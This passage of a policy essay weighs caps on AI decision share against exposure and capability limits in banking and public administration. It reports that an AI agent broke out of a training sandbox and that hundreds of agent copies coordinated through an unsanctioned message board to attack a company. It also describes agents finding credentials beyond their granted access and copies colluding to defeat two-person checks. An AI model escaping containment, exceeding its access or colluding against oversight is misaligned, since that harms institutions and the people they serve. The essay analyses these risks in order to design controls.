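The bank in the earlier example has $2 billion of capital and can tolerate losing $200 million to one model's failure. Suppose it gives an agent access to its payment system to send refunds. The agent makes no lending decisions, so its share of them is zero. But its credentials allow 60 payments an hour of up to $2 million each, and at night staff would need three hours to notice a problem. The bank could lose $360 million in that time. Halving the maximum payment would reduce the possible loss to $180 million, which is within the bank's tolerance.

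An exposure limit adapts well to agents because the bank can look up most of the figures it needs in its own settings, whereas a cap on decision share requires a guess about how badly a model might fail. Approval and spending limits, like those for loan officers, already provide such figures. Data access is harder to include because an agent that can read two million customer files has no obvious dollar exposure, though the bank could limit how many files the agent opens in a day.

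The bigger difficulty is that an agent may gain access nobody meant to give it. A borrower can't raise its own credit limit, but an agent that finds a password in a shared folder can raise the amount at stake. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after one of its agents broke out of a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. A bank should therefore measure what an agent could reach if it tried, perhaps by hiring security testers to start from the agent's account and see how far they get. The result would be an estimate, and a more capable agent might get further than the testers did.

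### Copies that help one another

The variance formula for correlated errors describes decisions that happen to go wrong at the same time, but copies of an agent can also cause one another to go wrong. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

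Suppose a bank runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a way to make one unauthorised payment of $25,000. If the copies can't communicate, on average one of them discovers it, and the expected loss is $25,000. If they can communicate, there is a 63% chance that at least one discovers it and tells the rest, and all 1,000 can then each make the payment. The expected loss is about $15.8 million, more than 600 times as much.

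Because the discoveries are independent in both cases, a validator who tested the copies separately and measured how often they failed together would find no correlation. Some credit models do allow for contagion, in which one company's bankruptcy makes its suppliers more likely to default, but the suppliers don't learn a way of defaulting from the bankrupt company.

Lenders often have one employee approve a loan and another release the money, which works because a dishonest employee would struggle to recruit a colleague. Communication between agents can also defeat this safeguard. If two copies of one agent fill the two roles, one may accept the other's explanation. A person or an unrelated system in the second role would be a better check, unless it routinely accepts what the agent tells it.

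The rule on connected borrowers still helps, because it assumes that all the copies act together. If the bank sets a single $2 million cap on the combined unauthorised payments of all 1,000 copies, and enforces it with software the agents can't change, it can lose no more than that however well they cooperate. The bank can't count spreading the work over many copies as a reduction in risk. A cap on decision share protects the bank much less, because agents from three vendors could each stay within a cap of one third and still coordinate by exchanging messages.

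### A validation can expire

An AI vendor may replace a model several times a year. Borrowers usually change more slowly, and loan contracts often require them to report a change of owner or a fall in profits. Suppose a bank needs three months to validate a new version and the vendor releases one every four months. If the bank has to switch on the day of release, it uses a validated model for only one month in four. If it can keep the old version until testing is finished, it always uses a validated one. A contract that guarantees access to the old version during testing therefore helps more than a faster validation team.

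A language model can change without notice, and the effects are hard to tell from ordinary variation in its answers. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, while a traditional algorithm always gives the same answer. To detect a change in the model, a bank could keep 2,000 old applications and run them through the system each week. If chance alone changes 1% of the decisions, about 20 should differ, and rarely more than 30. Sixty different decisions would be a strong sign that the model had changed.

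Such a test could easily miss a rare fault. If an update causes a mistake on one application in 5,000, there is a 67% chance that none of the 2,000 saved applications would reveal it. A bank that handles a million applications a year would make 200 such mistakes. A cap on the model's share would reduce that number in proportion but would not help the bank find the fault.

A validation can also stop being valid while the model stays the same, because its users change. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. The paper concludes that the dangerous capability is "not intelligence; it is persistence". A check at launch that no single answer can do much harm goes out of date as the user stops questioning the answers.

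If a cap counts the decisions a model determines in practice, the model's share can rise because officers catch fewer of its errors. In the earlier example, the model decided $5 billion of a bank's $20 billion of lending alone and made recommendations on another $12 billion. If officers miss 10% of planted errors when the system is new, 10% of the recommended lending also counts as the model's. Its total is then $6.2 billion, or 31%, which is within the cap of one third. If officers miss 70% a year later, its share is 67%. The bank has signed no new contract and the vendor has changed nothing, so only a repeat of the test would show the breach.

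### Mistakes that never come to light

Lenders see which loans default but rarely learn which rejected applicants would have repaid, so a model that wrongly refuses many people can appear to have improved. Suppose a model approves 60,000 loans, of which 2% default. After an update, it refuses 6,000 of those applicants, 5,700 of whom would have repaid. The default rate on the remaining loans falls to about 1.7%.

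If a sound loan earns $500 and a default costs $6,000, the bank has given up $2.85 million in profit to avoid $1.8 million in losses, and 5,700 sound borrowers have not received loans. The model would still seem to have improved to anyone who judged it by its defaults, so a regulator who let banks rely more on models with low default rates would be rewarding it for turning down sound borrowers.

Agents widen the problem because much of their work has no equivalent of a default. An agent might omit a clause from a loan contract, and the omission might matter only if the borrower goes bankrupt in a particular way ten years later. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that AI errors are difficult to detect, and that accuracy on some tasks can lead people to trust a system on others it can't yet do. A bank could have experts check a random sample of finished work, but if one task in 200 contains a subtle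 error and the experts recognise half of the errors they see, there is a 37% chance that they will find none in a sample of 400 tasks.

The method for setting a cap doesn't work here because it depends on how soon the bank would notice a failure. The example bank got a cap of one third by assuming it would notice within a year. If it took twenty years, the cap would be under 2%, and if it never noticed, no share would be small enough. A regulator could still choose a cap, but by judgment rather than calculation. Even if nobody noticed the failure, that cap would protect the applicants whom the faulty model never assessed.

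### A ministry has no capital

A bank with enough capital can lose $200 million on bad loans and keep operating. A hospital can hold insurance and a government can pay compensation, but money can't undo an amputation or a year in prison. Until 2019, Australia's government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The government agreed in 2020 to refund more than A$700 million, but the refunds came too late for people who had been unable to pay their rent in the meantime.

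A public body's closest equivalent to capital may be its ability to correct mistakes in time. Suppose a ministry rules on a million benefit claims a year, and a failing model would wrongly refuse an extra 5% of the claims it decided. If the model decided every claim, it would wrongly refuse an extra 50,000 a year. If the appeals tribunal can hear 10,000 extra cases a year, the model should decide at most a fifth of the claims.

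This calculation assumes that everyone wrongly refused will appeal. If only one in ten does, the tribunal would receive 5,000 extra cases even if the model made every decision. The tribunal would appear to be coping, while 45,000 people went without money they were owed. The ministry would need to review refusals itself rather than wait for appeals.

Public bodies also have less freedom to spread decisions over several models. A borrower refused by one bank can try another, so differences between banks are useful. A claimant has only one ministry, and the law generally requires it to treat people in the same circumstances alike. If it assigned claims at random to two models, it might grant a benefit to one family and refuse it to another in identical circumstances. The ministry could avoid this unfairness by running both models on every claim and sending disagreements to an official. That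 would cost more, and it would miss errors that both models make.

For decisions that nobody can reverse, the tolerable number of extra mistakes is close to zero, and so is the cap, so a limit on authority makes more sense. A court could let a model search case law or check a draft for errors but leave the sentence to a judge. Cecchetti and colleagues note that an AI failure in an energy grid or telephone network could quickly become a financial crisis, which limits on a bank's own models would not prevent. Banks therefore have an interest in how other institutions limit their AI systems.

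### The case for existing risk categories

The OCC has told its examiners to treat AI as part of the risks that banks already manage, and many firms agree. GFMA (2026), the trade association for large firms in global financial markets, asked the FSB in July for an approach that is principles-based, proportionate to the risk and technology-neutral. It pointed out that its members have long used AI.

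There are good reasons to manage AI agents within existing risk categories. Controlling access to the payment system is ordinary security work, and testing software before an update is ordinary change management. A separate AI department might be staffed by people who understand language models but not payments. The FSB said in August that the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk, and its chair asked for better recovery plans and more resilient suppliers, both familiar subjects. Banks can still add new controls within the existing categories, and the FSB called for new controls in June as AI becomes more autonomous, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

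The approach is weakest where agents work together across departments. If a lending agent and a payments agent cooperate to get around a control, credit staff and payments staff may each see only part of what happened. The approach also doesn't help a court or ministry that has never had risk limits like a bank's.

A share cap is compatible with much of the industry's position. It would be technology-neutral, since the same cap could apply to a decision tree and a language model, and weighting decisions by what is at stake would keep it roughly proportionate. A bank could include it among its credit limits. The main disagreement is over whether a regulator should set the number, and firms fairly point out that nobody yet knows what it should be.

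### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers worry less about AI making mistakes than about people no longer making the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system seized power and each one did what its users asked.

They argue that the economy and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because businesses need workers and customers and governments need taxpayers. By their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI could do most of the work, businesses and governments could prosper while most people did badly, and the usual pressure to correct this would weaken.

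Competition would push companies to hand work to AI agents, even if none of them had decided that people should stop running the business. Suppose one insurer has staff review every claim, which takes ten days, and a rival lets an agent settle claims in an hour and charges less. Customers move to the rival, and the first insurer has to follow or close. Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in others. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, including any demands to limit AI.

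"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking "the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems", which is close to decision share. It also suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting AI's autonomy in some areas, but predicts that such limits will "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more valuable the decisions a company has to keep from AI, the more it gains by evading the limits. Countries without such limits would also gain an economic advantage over those with them.

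A cap on any one model's share would do very little about this. Three unconnected models could each decide a third of a bank's lending without breaching the cap, leaving nothing for people to decide. A regulator who shared Kulveit and colleagues' fear would need to set a minimum share for people instead. Such a minimum would also help some staff keep their skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in human skills once they anticipate automation. A bank whose experienced loan officers have all left can't easily return lending decisions to people, however badly a model performs.

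Counting the human share would be difficult. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams work faster but produce results that reflect human values less well, they could still win, and a person would officially have made every decision.

The argument has drawn two criticisms. The first, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so the decline could change course or reverse. In this account, the expectation of powerful AI might itself cause the greatest upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can start the run that ruins it. The objection is fair against any forecast of smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance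 would succeed, or that it would begin before people had lost the means to resist.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing over decisions would be bad. It suggests that people are often selfish and incompetent, that an AI system that reliably pursued their interests might serve them better, and that refusing to hand over control could therefore be a grave mistake. It also suggests that society could deal with problems as they emerge. The answer depends largely on whether people would keep real power as owners of AI companies. Sceptics of gradual disempowerment expect them to, while others reply that ownership is secure only if the government that enforces it is secure too.

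The reply about timing is more relevant to a cap. Waiting works if people can see problems emerge and still reverse them. The wrongful refusals described above would be hard to see, and a lender without loan officers would be slow to reverse course. Even someone who thinks the larger fear is overblown could accept a modest human minimum, because it could keep a reversal possible at limited cost.

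### Limiting capability instead

Others would limit how capable AI systems become rather than how many decisions they make. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on superintelligence relative to people. (Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses human ability, not what the OCC calls "super intelligence".) OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

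Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average (the square root of their product) is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A model that predicts better has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. The measure describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text.

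Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival developer Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would also be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

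In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much this gap matters. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capabilities index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once developers had a strong reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

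The proposal also leaves out the details that make a bank's exposure limit enforceable. As Constantin notes, it doesn't give the first threshold, say who would check compliance or set a penalty. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary that borrows the post's title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since OpenAI did say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But a lending limit without a number wouldn't restrict how much a bank could lend.

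Limits on share and on capability would catch different dangers:

| | Limit on share | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Banks and other users | Developers |
| A mediocre model decides most small loans | Restricts the model's use | Has no effect |
| A highly capable agent handles a few invoices | Has no effect | May delay the agent's release |
| Easiest way around it | Describe the model's decisions as something else | Improve the model after pretraining |

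A capability limit could reduce the risk that agents escape their controls or teach one another to do so, and it would protect hospitals and courts as well as banks. It would not help a recent immigrant whom every lender turns down because of its ordinary scoring model.

A share cap would also need less agreement than shared rules for AI developers. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Those rules would have to bind rival companies, including some in rival countries. A bank regulator could impose a share cap on every bank it supervises without asking any developer, though the banks might then complain about competitors abroad.
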